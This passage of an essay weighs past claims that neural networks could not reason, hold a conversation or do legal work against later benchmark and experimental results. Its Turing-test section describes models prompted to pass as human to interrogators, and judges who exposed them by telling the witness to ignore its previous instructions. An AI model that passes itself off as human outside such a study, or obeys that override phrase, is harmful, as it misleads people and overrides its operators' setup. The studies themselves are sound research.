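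Lake and Baroni then added some combined commands with "jump" to the training set. The networks scored 38.3% on the rest when eight were added and 88.4% when 32 were added. They did generalize, but gradually, whereas someone who has found the rule needs no extra examples. The errors were also odd. For example, one network correctly handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

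In a translation test, a network was trained on "I am daxy" and its French translation a thousand times. It then correctly translated only one of eight simple variations such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". When the ordinary word "tired" replaced "daxy", it translated all eight correctly.

Other researchers disputed what SCAN measured. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that the benchmark does not necessarily test for strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) introduced new splits that tested the networks on new combinations of words they knew well, such as "jump", "around" and "right". The networks generalized considerably more, but still without learning the rules. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reported that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but still made unsystematic mistakes. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model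 by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) described a purpose-built design that substantially improved the "jump" score.

A general-purpose language model later solved almost all of the benchmark after being shown how to break up long commands. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave an OpenAI model 14 examples of breaking a long command into shorter ones and solving them in order. It scored at least 99% on every split of the benchmark, including the one with longer sequences. When the examples showed step-by-step reasoning without breaking up the commands, it scored 16% on longer sequences. The low score suggests that the model had not memorised the answers from the web. The difference between the scores also shows that the model could apply the rules but usually failed on long commands unless the examples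 showed how to break them up.

Lake and Baroni published their own solution, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, in *Nature* in 2023. They used a small, standard Transformer and changed only the training. Each practice problem had its own invented words and examples, so the network had to work out what the words meant from those examples instead of remembering meanings from earlier problems. On a test with made-up words, it answered correctly about as often as people did, roughly 80% of the time. It also made almost no errors on the "jump" test, but it still failed on longer sequences.

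Their 2017 paper had suggested this approach, "learning to learn", as one of several possible remedies. Its conclusion that systematic generalization was "still beyond the grasp" of leading networks described the networks of the time, so the verdict is "overtaken". The 2023 result is awkward for both camps because it needed neither symbolic rules inside the network nor a huge network. Large language models may have had similar practice by accident, from documents that define their own terms.

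In later tests, models had difficulty with problems that required longer chains of steps. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. Models that write out their working at length have since done far better at multiplication.

In 2017, Chollet wrote that deep networks could only handle inputs very close to their training data. In 2019 he designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, within the organisers' cost limit. Chollet commented that passing showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" and more than memorized skill, but gave little indication of how close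 a system was to human intelligence.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that the new reasoning models had a hard limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested them on puzzles that can be made bigger while the rules stay the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then move the $n-1$ back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

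$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1,$$

which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on small puzzles but much better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, neither kind solved any. Giving a model the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. One model made around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about five in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. This looks like the effect of having seen the Tower of Hanoi much more often in training.

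The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles have no solution, because six pairs of people cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The Apple team had marked the models wrong for not solving them. The models also had to list every move, and a long list could exceed the maximum length of their answers. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, the models wrote one that worked for 15 disks. He later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. He was right about the impossible puzzles, but the length limit explains only some of the failures, since models also made wrong moves long before they reached it.

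Marcus defended the Apple paper. He acknowledged that many people also make mistakes on the puzzle with eight disks, but argued that we build computers to do better than people at such tasks, and that an ordinary program solves the puzzle at any size. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026), he cited a study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues as further support. Their hybrid of a neural network and symbolic planning used nearly a hundred times less energy than the neural system they compared it with. Marcus conceded that this system was purpose-built and that hybrids would not solve every problem.

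The mathematical proofs that models produced in 2026 make the Apple results look much less like a general limit on reasoning. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems, along with a version that a proof-checking program can verify. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. OpenAI posted hundreds of other manuscripts the same day. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model behind them had received most of its problems in a single prompt.

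Listing 1,023 moves without a mistake requires stamina but no ideas, and a mathematician might well fail at it. The Apple team found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, but this was little evidence about whether models could find long arguments. The proofs also refute Chollet's claim that reasoning was out of reach however much data a network had.

### Do tools vindicate the critics?

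A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program is using the kind of symbolic software that Marcus had recommended for years. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that leading developers had quietly adopted hybrids of neural networks and symbolic software after disparaging the idea for a decade. On 27 May 2026, he called the developers' use of tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years.

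He already held this position in 2018, when he published a paper with a section headed "Symbol-manipulation, and the need for hybrid models" and urged the field to treat deep learning as "one tool among many". Agents that run code, search the web and submit proofs to a checker fit that wording well. Symbolic software also helps in training, because a program determines which attempts at a problem earn a reward.

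His opponents say that the core of these systems is still a scaled-up network. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued that a neural network can learn to handle symbols without a separate symbolic part. When Chollet suggested that o3 worked by searching for programs, Nat McAleese of OpenAI described its predecessor as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as a continuation of the same approach.

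The International Mathematical Olympiad comes close to testing whether neural networks need symbolic software to reason. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems, which combined neural networks with formal proof software, scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's model had no access to tools. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different and the later models had a year of other improvements. Still, it is hard to argue that the symbolic software did the essential reasoning when later models scored higher without it.

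The 2018 paper also proposed a division of labour, which fits today's agents much less well. Marcus wrote that deep learning "excels at perceptual classification" and symbolic systems "excel at inference and abstraction". In today's agents, the network does most of the inference. It chooses what program to write, which lemma to try and how to interpret a failed test, and the symbolic tool runs the program or checks the proof. The 2019 statements fit worst. Nobody built an innate grasp of time, space and causality into these systems, yet a network trained on statistical patterns in text does the reading that Marcus and Davis said deep learning would not manage.

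Chollet's 2017 forecast has partly held up. He predicted systems that would combine algorithmic modules for "reasoning, search, and abstraction" with neural networks for intuition and pattern recognition. Such systems now exist, but neural networks do much of the reasoning. Chollet is still pursuing his original version. According to The Decoder, his new lab, NDEA, plans to use deep learning to narrow down the possibilities and a symbolic component to assemble a program for each new problem from a growing library of parts.

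## Claims that machines could never hold a conversation

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Jobst Landgrebe, then at the Cologne company Cognotekt, and the philosopher Barry Smith called it "for mathematical reasons impossible" for a machine to master human dialogue in full generality. Their claim covered every way of programming a computer, whereas Marcus and Chollet doubted one way of building AI and expected others to do better.

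### The argument of 2019

The argument has two premises. The first is that nobody can build a mathematical model of what people do in dialogue, so no program could do what they do, because programs implement mathematical models. The second is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer's ability to mimic human intelligence, requires the ability to converse. If both are true, AGI is impossible.

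Landgrebe and Smith set a demanding standard for conversation. The machine must be able to talk aloud with a person for any length of time, behaving as a human partner would and not just answering questions. The person must not have to make the special effort that people make with machines. The machine must also be able to see the person, because a gesture or facial expression can change what a remark means.

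They saw three obstacles to training such a machine. The most mathematical is that dialogue fits no known type of model. Many models of processes that unfold over time assume the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present one:

$$P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t, X_{t-1}, \ldots, X_1) = P(X_{t+1} \mid X_t).$$

Conversation doesn't work like this. In their example, something Mary says in round 7 sends Jack back to a remark from round 3, which reminds him of an experience that Mary knows nothing about. His reply makes sense to him but surprises her. They also argued that neural networks can predict road traffic or electricity use because the patterns repeat, and that dialogue lacks the regularities these networks depend on.

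They also argue that no collection of examples could be large enough, because dialogue varies as much as human culture does. Their last objection is that a transcript doesn't record how each speaker interpreted the other, and a machine cannot fully recover this from the words. They say reinforcement learning would not help, because it needs a score that a machine can assign automatically, and a conversation has no winner on which to base one.

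The chatbots of the day seemed to support this claim. Microsoft's XiaoIce gave bland replies such as "I don't know" and became less coherent as a chat went on, and they thought anyone would realise immediately that it wasn't human. They gave GPT-2 one paragraph, noting that it had answered only 4.1% of the questions on one test correctly. They called it "magical thinking" to expect proper use of language to emerge once computers had enough storage and power.

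They qualified the claim slightly, writing that modelling dialogue was out of reach "given our current mathematics". They also allowed that an entity with real intentions, able to change itself as evolution changed our ancestors, might come to converse.

### The Turing test and a $20,000 bet

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In the standard version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass as the human, and then says which is which. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell them apart. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the often-quoted threshold of five minutes and 70% comes from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

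For decades, no machine came close to holding a conversation. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, ended without anyone winning its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the winner's chosen charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text for two hours apiece, 24 hours in total. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

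Kapor (2002) predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by a set date, not that none ever could. He argued that computers can't have human experiences because they lack a body, senses, feelings and awareness, and that without those experiences a computer cannot fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". He also argued that most knowledge of experience is tacit and never written down, so a machine that learned from books would never acquire it.

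The bet is still open. Kurzweil has been strict about it, and in 2014 he rejected Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that contest organisers said had passed (*How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014). On the public prediction site Metaculus, forecasters answering a question about this bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), have put the chance that a machine will pass at 85%.

### The three-party experiment

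Language models first did well on an easier version of the test, with one conversation partner instead of two. In a 2023 online game, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They identified bots correctly only 60% of the time.

Judges find the three-party version easier, because they can compare the machine directly with a real person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online workers. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge had up to five minutes to message the human and the machine on a split screen. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

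Every language model received some recent news and a prompt stating that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. Some also received the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

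| Machine | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, online workers | Win rate, all games | Its human rivals, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 79% |

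A model passed if it did not do significantly worse than 50%. With the persona, both models passed, and GPT-4.5 did significantly better than 50% in both groups.

### Short chats, coached models and untrained judges

Five minutes is short, and judges in the first study did better against LLaMa in longer games. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another study in which 205 online workers had to talk for the full 15 minutes. GPT-5, used because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games. LLaMa won 56%, as before, and ELIZA won 17%. Tripling the time did not help the judges, though 15 minutes is still far less than the two hours Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on.

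The persona made a large difference. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. The models evidently needed to be told how to seem human. This affects how much credit the model deserves, but a programmed machine that needs a page of instructions is still a programmed machine, so the result still counts against claims of impossibility.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) makes a subtler objection, that a machine should never beat people at this test. If judges pick the machine as the human 73% of the time, it is not indistinguishable from a person, because someone who knew the pattern could reverse the usual choice and be right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, and that the test measures how well a witness matches the judge's idea of a person. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because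 they thought an AI would not be so rude. The objection is a good reason not to call the models perfect imitations, but it doesn't support the view that people would quickly recognize them as machines.

A more serious weakness is that the judges were untrained. They had no special incentive to get the answer right, and most made small talk. The most accurate were the few who typed nonsense or tried tricks such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. A trained judge would start with such methods, so the experiment did not test the kind of smart judge Kapor had in mind. However, judges who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the rest.

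Judges might also do better when they share a culture with the human witness. The undergraduates beat the online workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the model. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 47% of the time, wrong 44% and undecided in the rest. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that using a smaller language helped the judges.

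### Which premise gave way

The premise that nobody can model human dialogue could mean that nobody can model the process inside people that produces their remarks, with all their memories and changing intentions. This may well be true, since no dataset contains the private memory behind Jack's reply in round 7. But Mary can't predict that reply either, and she still manages to talk to him. She and a machine both only have to answer sensibly once he has spoken.

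Landgrebe and Smith's argument holds only if nobody can write a program that produces suitable replies, which is false for typed chats of up to 15 minutes. They came close to seeing the problem when they noted that people decide on their next remark and don't have to predict it, whereas a machine has to compute a prediction. But they then required the machine's predictions to match human expectations very accurately. A remark usually has many acceptable answers, and a machine needs to find only one of them.

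The Markov property turned out not to matter. A language model bases each word on all the preceding text that it can take in,

$$P(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_t),$$

so a remark from round 3 is still available in round 7. The obstacle about data also proved smaller than it looked, because a model can learn from all sorts of writing and does not need an example of every possible conversation. Judges who asked about human experiences were among the least successful. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because so much text describes things like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. This counts against Kapor's argument from tacit knowledge too. Some of what people know from experience may never reach the page, but the judges did not manage to expose the machines by asking about it.

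The claim about reinforcement learning proved wrong. Developers collected people's ratings of replies and trained a second network to predict them, which provided the automatic score that conversation supposedly lacked.

A machine therefore doesn't have to reproduce the process behind human dialogue to take part in it. Landgrebe and Smith compared dialogue with the global climate, which they also consider impossible to model. But meteorologists forecast tomorrow's weather well, even though they can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year. Conversation may be similar, with models performing well for an hour and poorly over a month. None of this refutes the premise that AGI requires dialogue, but that premise no longer leads to the conclusion that AGI is impossible.

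### The reply to current systems

Landgrebe and Smith extended the argument in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate it in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over time for one case equals the average over many cases. They borrow an example of a process that is not. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, since

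$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 + 0.6) = 1.05,$$

but a typical player's money shrinks by about 5% a round, since $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.95$. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the situations a model encounters in use will always differ from its training data. Good results in training therefore don't guarantee good results later. This is right, but it doesn't show that a model must fail, which an impossibility claim requires. They also predict that machines will not cope with word sequences absent from their training data. Read literally, this has already failed, because machines now cope with messages of twenty words or more, almost all of which are new sequences.

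The paper also criticizes benchmarks. It cites OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of 138 audited problems in a well-known programming benchmark had serious flaws, and evidence that models had seen some of the answers. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks don't prove their own thesis. These criticisms apply much less to a Turing test, because a new judge makes up new questions in every game. The paper does not discuss the Turing test results.

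### When the claim stops being scorable

Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that none of these tests is the conversation they described, because the chats were typed and the machine could not see the other person. They had already said in 2019 that Turing's test was not a useful criterion for AGI. Speech also seems to be harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging whether the replies in spoken dialogues came from a human or a machine were right about 73% of the time. The claim that no machine meets the full 2019 standard has therefore held so far. But no test can show that a machine can converse for *any* length of time, so testers would have to choose a length, as Kapor and Kurzweil did.

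They could also reply that a machine's chat is not really conversation, because the machine has no intentions behind its words. In 2019 they attached a prediction to this idea, that most people would quickly sense that something was wrong. That prediction can be scored, and for short typed chats it has failed. Without it, nothing a machine did could count against the claim, so the claim could not be scored. The wider debate has the same problem. According to Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, some people accept that language models have passed the Turing test and still deny that they are intelligent, while others deny that they have passed.

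Microsoft researchers reported that XiaoIce had long-term relationships with many of its 660 million users. In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith replied that its flaws would prevent "any sane user" from forming one. This claim can't be tested, because anyone who did form such a relationship could be dismissed as not sane.

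## Claims about legal drafting and legal argument

Much of a lawyer's job is reading and writing, and by the mid-2010s several legal scholars expected software to take over most of it. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, thought these forecasts were exaggerated. Dana Remus was a law professor at the University of North Carolina and Frank Levy an economist at MIT. Over 18 months they interviewed computer scientists, software developers and practising lawyers, and they obtained billing records that showed how lawyers spent their time. They had circulated a draft of the article in 2015, and it looked ahead roughly a decade.

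They described the analysis as "admittedly linear". It extended the trends they could see, and they accepted that it might underestimate a radical innovation. But they thought that anyone who predicted such an innovation should explain how it would work, and that Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, was not an explanation. Google researchers introduced the Transformer the year the article came out.

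### How lawyers spend their time

The records came from Sky Analytics, which checks law firms' invoices for corporate clients, and covered 2012 to early 2015. The 2014 invoices totaled $2.31 billion. Remus and Levy grouped 114 billing codes into 13 types of task and judged how much existing and near-term software would reduce lawyers' work on each. The shares below are for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

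| Task | Share of billed hours | Expected effect of software |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | 4.1% | Strong |
| Legal analysis and strategy | 28.5% | Moderate |
| Document drafting | 5.0% | Moderate |
| Case administration | 3.7% | Moderate |
| Due diligence | 2.0% | Moderate |
| Legal research | 0.5% | Moderate |
| Court appearances and preparation | 13.9% | Light |
| Legal writing | 11.4% | Light |
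| Advising clients | 9.3% | Light |
| Fact investigation | 9.2% | Light |
| Other communication | 8.8% | Light |
| Negotiation | 3.0% | Light |
| Document management | 0.4% | Light |

The records leave out lawyers who practise alone, about 40% of the profession, and freelance contract lawyers. The figure for legal research is probably too low, since clients dislike paying for research and partners sometimes bill it as something else. Document review, which means sorting through documents that the other side in a lawsuit has asked for, took up surprisingly little time because firms had already passed much of it to cheaper contract lawyers.

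### Why a will is easier than a brief

Remus and Levy reasoned that software can do a task only if someone can turn the lawyer's thinking into instructions. For some tasks programmers can write the rules themselves. Where nobody can state the rules, a program can estimate them from examples. To predict how a judge will rule, for instance, it fits an equation to the judge's past decisions:

$$Y_i = \beta_1 X_{1i} + \beta_2 X_{2i} + \cdots + \varepsilon_i$$

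Here $Y_i$ is 1 if the plaintiff wins case $i$ and 0 if the defendant does. The $X$s are features of the case, the $\beta$s are weights that the program estimates, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the features don't explain. The method works only if the judge decides consistently and the new case resembles the old ones. If every past plaintiff was a woman, the prediction may go wrong when the plaintiff is a man.

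Software of this kind was already good at document review. Lawyers marked one or two thousand documents as relevant or not, and the program learned from this sample how to sort the hundreds of thousands that remained. Studies had found that such programs could miss fewer relevant documents than lawyers did and pick out fewer irrelevant ones.

The article distinguishes document drafting, which means producing wills, deeds and contracts, from legal writing. Remus and Levy considered document drafting structured work because lawyers had used templates for it long before computers. They expected new software to have only a moderate effect, since templates had already saved much of the time.

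Legal writing, such as a brief, states the law and applies it to a set of facts. Some commentators thought programs would soon write briefs, because the Associated Press was already publishing automated reports of baseball games. Remus and Levy replied that a baseball game has fixed rules and a final score, so a program can reconstruct it from the record of every pitch and slot the players' names into prewritten phrases. In a brief, they argued, the writer has to work out both which law applies and which facts matter, and each depends on the other.

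One expert claim from 2015 to 2019 was that the use of precedent is "exceedingly difficult (and currently impossible) to model for a computer". One past case can support two opposite positions. Suppose a court held that a landlord had to repair a broken staircase. A tenant's lawyer will say the case covers lifts too, and the landlord's lawyer will say it covers only stairs. Each lawyer has to place the case in a line of other cases and separate the court's binding ruling from its non-binding remarks. A lawyer may also borrow a concept from another area of law to argue for a new legal theory.

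The company Ross Intelligence was already selling software that answered legal questions with a two-page memo. Remus and Levy guessed that it picked out passages that people had labelled as background, claims or evidence and put them into a template, so they did not see it as a sign of much progress to come. But they used phrases like "currently" and "at least for now" in nearly every statement about what software couldn't do.

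### Reworking the estimate

To estimate how many hours software would replace, Remus and Levy assigned a percentage to each size of effect. For document review they assumed that software would replace 85% of lawyers' hours, a deliberately high figure. For moderate effects they used 19%, based on a bank department that handled problem cheques. When the bank replaced paper cheques with digital images, the department went from 650 employees to 470, a cut of 28%. Remus and Levy attributed two-thirds of the cut to the images and the rest to a reorganisation. For light effects they used 5%, from a study of 42 medical practices that had adopted electronic records.

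The sum is then

$$0.85 \times 4.1 + 0.19 \times 39.7 + 0.05 \times 56.0 = 3.5 + 7.5 + 2.8 = 13.8.$$

Remus and Levy estimated that the software would reduce demand for lawyers' hours by 13%. One of their tables lists the moderate tasks at 39.0% of hours instead of 39.7%, but using the lower figure only reduces the calculated total to 13.7%. The difference from 13% is trivial compared with the guesswork in the inputs, and they conceded that some readers might find the calculation unhelpful. Assuming that firms would take five years to adopt the software, they put the fall in demand at 2.5% a year. Labour productivity in American business was growing by a little under 1.5% a year, so even this "modest" effect would have been fast by ordinary standards.

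The records show who billed the hours, so the same calculation can be done for each level of seniority. It gives a reduction of about 17% for associates in their first two years, 14% for more senior associates and 12% for partners. This gap is much smaller than one would expect if software mainly threatened junior lawyers, as is commonly believed. Juniors do more document review than partners, but they also spend more of their time investigating facts, which often means interviewing people.

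The estimate depends heavily on how Remus and Levy classified each task. If software cut hours on legal writing by 85% instead of 5%, the total reduction would rise from 14% to about 23%. If it cut hours by 85% on everything lawyers do at a desk, including analysis and strategy, the total would be about 49%. That scenario would still leave most of the 44% of their time that lawyers spend dealing with clients, witnesses, opponents and courts.

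### The forecasts they were arguing against

The *New York Times* ran the headline "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software" in 2011. Remus and Levy quote bolder statements by scholars. Richard and Daniel Susskind, in their 2015 book *The Future of the Professions*, expected increasingly capable machines to take on many of the tasks of lawyers and other professionals, either alone or with non-specialist users. The law professors John McGinnis and Russell Pearce wrote in 2014 that machine intelligence would bring about "the end of lawyers' monopoly". Paul Lippe and Daniel Martin Katz went furthest, seeing "no need for lawyers" outside the specialised and expensive work of large firms once services like LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, were fully enhanced with AI.

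Remus and Levy mainly objected that nobody had checked how lawyers spent their time. For example, scholars were saying that automated document review was displacing junior associates, but they didn't know how much time junior associates had spent on it. In the largest firms, it was 8.5% of their hours.

They also complained that a forecast about an undefined future can't be proved or refuted. The criticism is fair to Lippe and Katz, who gave a condition ("once we have") and no date, but less fair to the Susskinds, whose claim was mostly about tasks.

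### Legal questions without a right answer

Good lawyers disagree on many questions of contract law, so a test can't simply mark answers right or wrong. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts which of two answers they would rather give to a student. Sixteen professors from fourteen American law schools, who all taught from the same casebook, wrote questions like those first-year students ask, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor then answered ten questions that other professors had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

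The professors made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who or what had written the answers. When one answer came from a colleague and the other from a model, they chose the model's about 75% of the time. All sixteen preferred the models overall, and the lowest rate for any professor was 56%. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of the professors' as harmful to a student's learning.

Remus and Levy said that the interplay of law and fact made legal writing hard to automate. The result that bears most directly on this claim concerns hypotheticals, short invented disputes in which the student must work out how a rule applies to new facts. Gemini won 74% of its comparisons on hypotheticals, only slightly less than the 77% it won on questions about what a case or statute says.

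The professors were at a disadvantage because they were asked to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to do no research. Most answers were between 50 and 108 words long. Longer answers tended to win, although differences in length and style explained only part of the models' lead. A professor who gave worse quick answers than Gemini might well write a better brief.

### Guessing the missing clause

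In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested legal inference against a known answer. They took real signed contracts, hid one clause in each, and asked readers to work out from the rest what the clause would say about a dispute. BERT's training had used the same method on single words. In one contract, a booking agency was due a commission for arranging a rapper's concert, but the rapper slipped, fell and had to cancel. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if there was no performance, unless its own gross negligence was to blame.

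Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Across three contracts, 465 members of the public averaged 55%, 48 lawyers and judges averaged 59%, and six models averaged 88%. The lawyers had a median of 18.5 years in practice, but they were a convenience sample recruited partly through law school alumni. Arbel and Hoffman then tried the method on 119 other contracts, and the models did well on those too.

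Memorisation is unlikely to explain the result. The contracts came from court filings. Arbel and Hoffman found only one of the three in free online archives, and the models did worst on that one. When they rewrote individual terms, the models' predictions shifted in the direction the new wording implied.

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general patterns in such deals, and a third from the particular wording. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden clause was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. This is consistent with Remus and Levy's warning that programs that learn from data do poorly in situations their data didn't cover, though the models still beat every group of people on the unusual clauses.

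The models also made the same mistake on a follow-up question about a dispute over surplus bottles. The right answer was that the manufacturer could charge either the current market price or its costs, but none of the 84 runs that had got the main question right chose it. Eighty-one chose the contract price, probably because a price list appears at the start of the contract. People did much better. A law firm that asked several models for a second opinion would have got the same wrong answer from each.

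### Applying precedent

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested the use of precedent with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. Each participant decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The legal question was whether someone who helps an army that commits crimes is guilty only if the help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Half of the participants received a real precedent that did not require specific direction, which favored upholding the conviction, and the other half received one that did. The researchers also varied a legally irrelevant factor, whether the defendant was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation or was unrepentant and mocked the court.

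Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. When precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. Overall, GPT-4o was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when precedent was against it, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges showed no significant response to precedent and were harder on the unsympathetic defendant.

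GPT-4o behaved much like the students. Posner and Saran take this as a sign that it was a worse judge than the professionals, because nobody thinks that students make better judges. That is reasonable, since judging may call for bending a rule to avoid a bad result. But Remus and Levy made a narrower claim, that no one could model the use of precedent, and GPT-4o used precedent more consistently than the judges did.

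Newer models mostly behaved the same way. In twelve of fourteen further runs with various models and settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. In one of the other two, GPT-4.1 was more likely to uphold the conviction when precedent pointed to reversal.

The experiment left out much of what a lawyer does with precedent. A lawyer has to find the relevant case and often argue that it doesn't apply. The experiment gave the model the one case that mattered, and GPT-4o read only a summary of it because the full text was too long. There is a little evidence that GPT-4o could argue both sides. When asked how five fictional judges with different legal philosophies would decide the appeal, it wrote reasons for two of them to uphold the conviction and for two to reverse it, though only a few sentences for each.

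### A failed exam in Poland

None of these experiments covers a whole brief. The closest is a 2025 test in which three models each wrote a judgment for the exam that qualifies people to decide disputes about public contracts in Poland. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave the models that year's questions after the human candidates had finished. The researchers had not seen the questions beforehand and had to keep to the candidates' time limits. The official examiners marked the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass.

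| Model | Examiners' mark | Examiners' mark for use of legal provisions (out of 30) | Mark from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 0 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Bielik (a small Polish model) | 8 | 0 | 85 |

The models could search legislation and past decisions, while the human candidates had to rely on memory. Even so, the models' judgments misapplied provisions and cited some that do not exist. The examiners granted that GPT-4.1's text resembled a real ruling, though one said that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". It got the composition of the panel wrong and, according to the examiners, invented a problem that was not in the case.

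In separate tests on about a hundred earlier cases, the same models were excellent at formal tasks, such as finding the date of an appeal and checking whether the fee had been paid. GPT-4.1 averaged above 98%. As Remus and Levy's distinction predicts, the models did structured work almost perfectly but failed at reasoned legal writing.

The GPT-4.1 result is weaker evidence about what models can do in December 2026. Unlike later reasoning models, GPT-4.1 doesn't work through a problem at length before answering. ChatGPT went from failing the University of Tokyo's entrance exam in 2024 to beating its best candidates in 2026. Polish procurement law is also a small subject in a language with much less text than English. Rerunning the test with current models would give better evidence than any argument about the old result.

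GPT-4o gave all three judgments marks between 85 and 90, with little difference between the worst and the best, which is a reason for caution about testing legal AI with a model as the judge. Salinas and colleagues also used a model, Llama 4 Maverick, to rank newer models than the two their professors had assessed, and it placed all of them above the professors. They first checked that Maverick's choices agreed with the professors' majority, which gives some protection against unreliable judging. But their finding about Gemini and NotebookLM is much more secure than the ranking because it rests on people's choices.

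### Invented law

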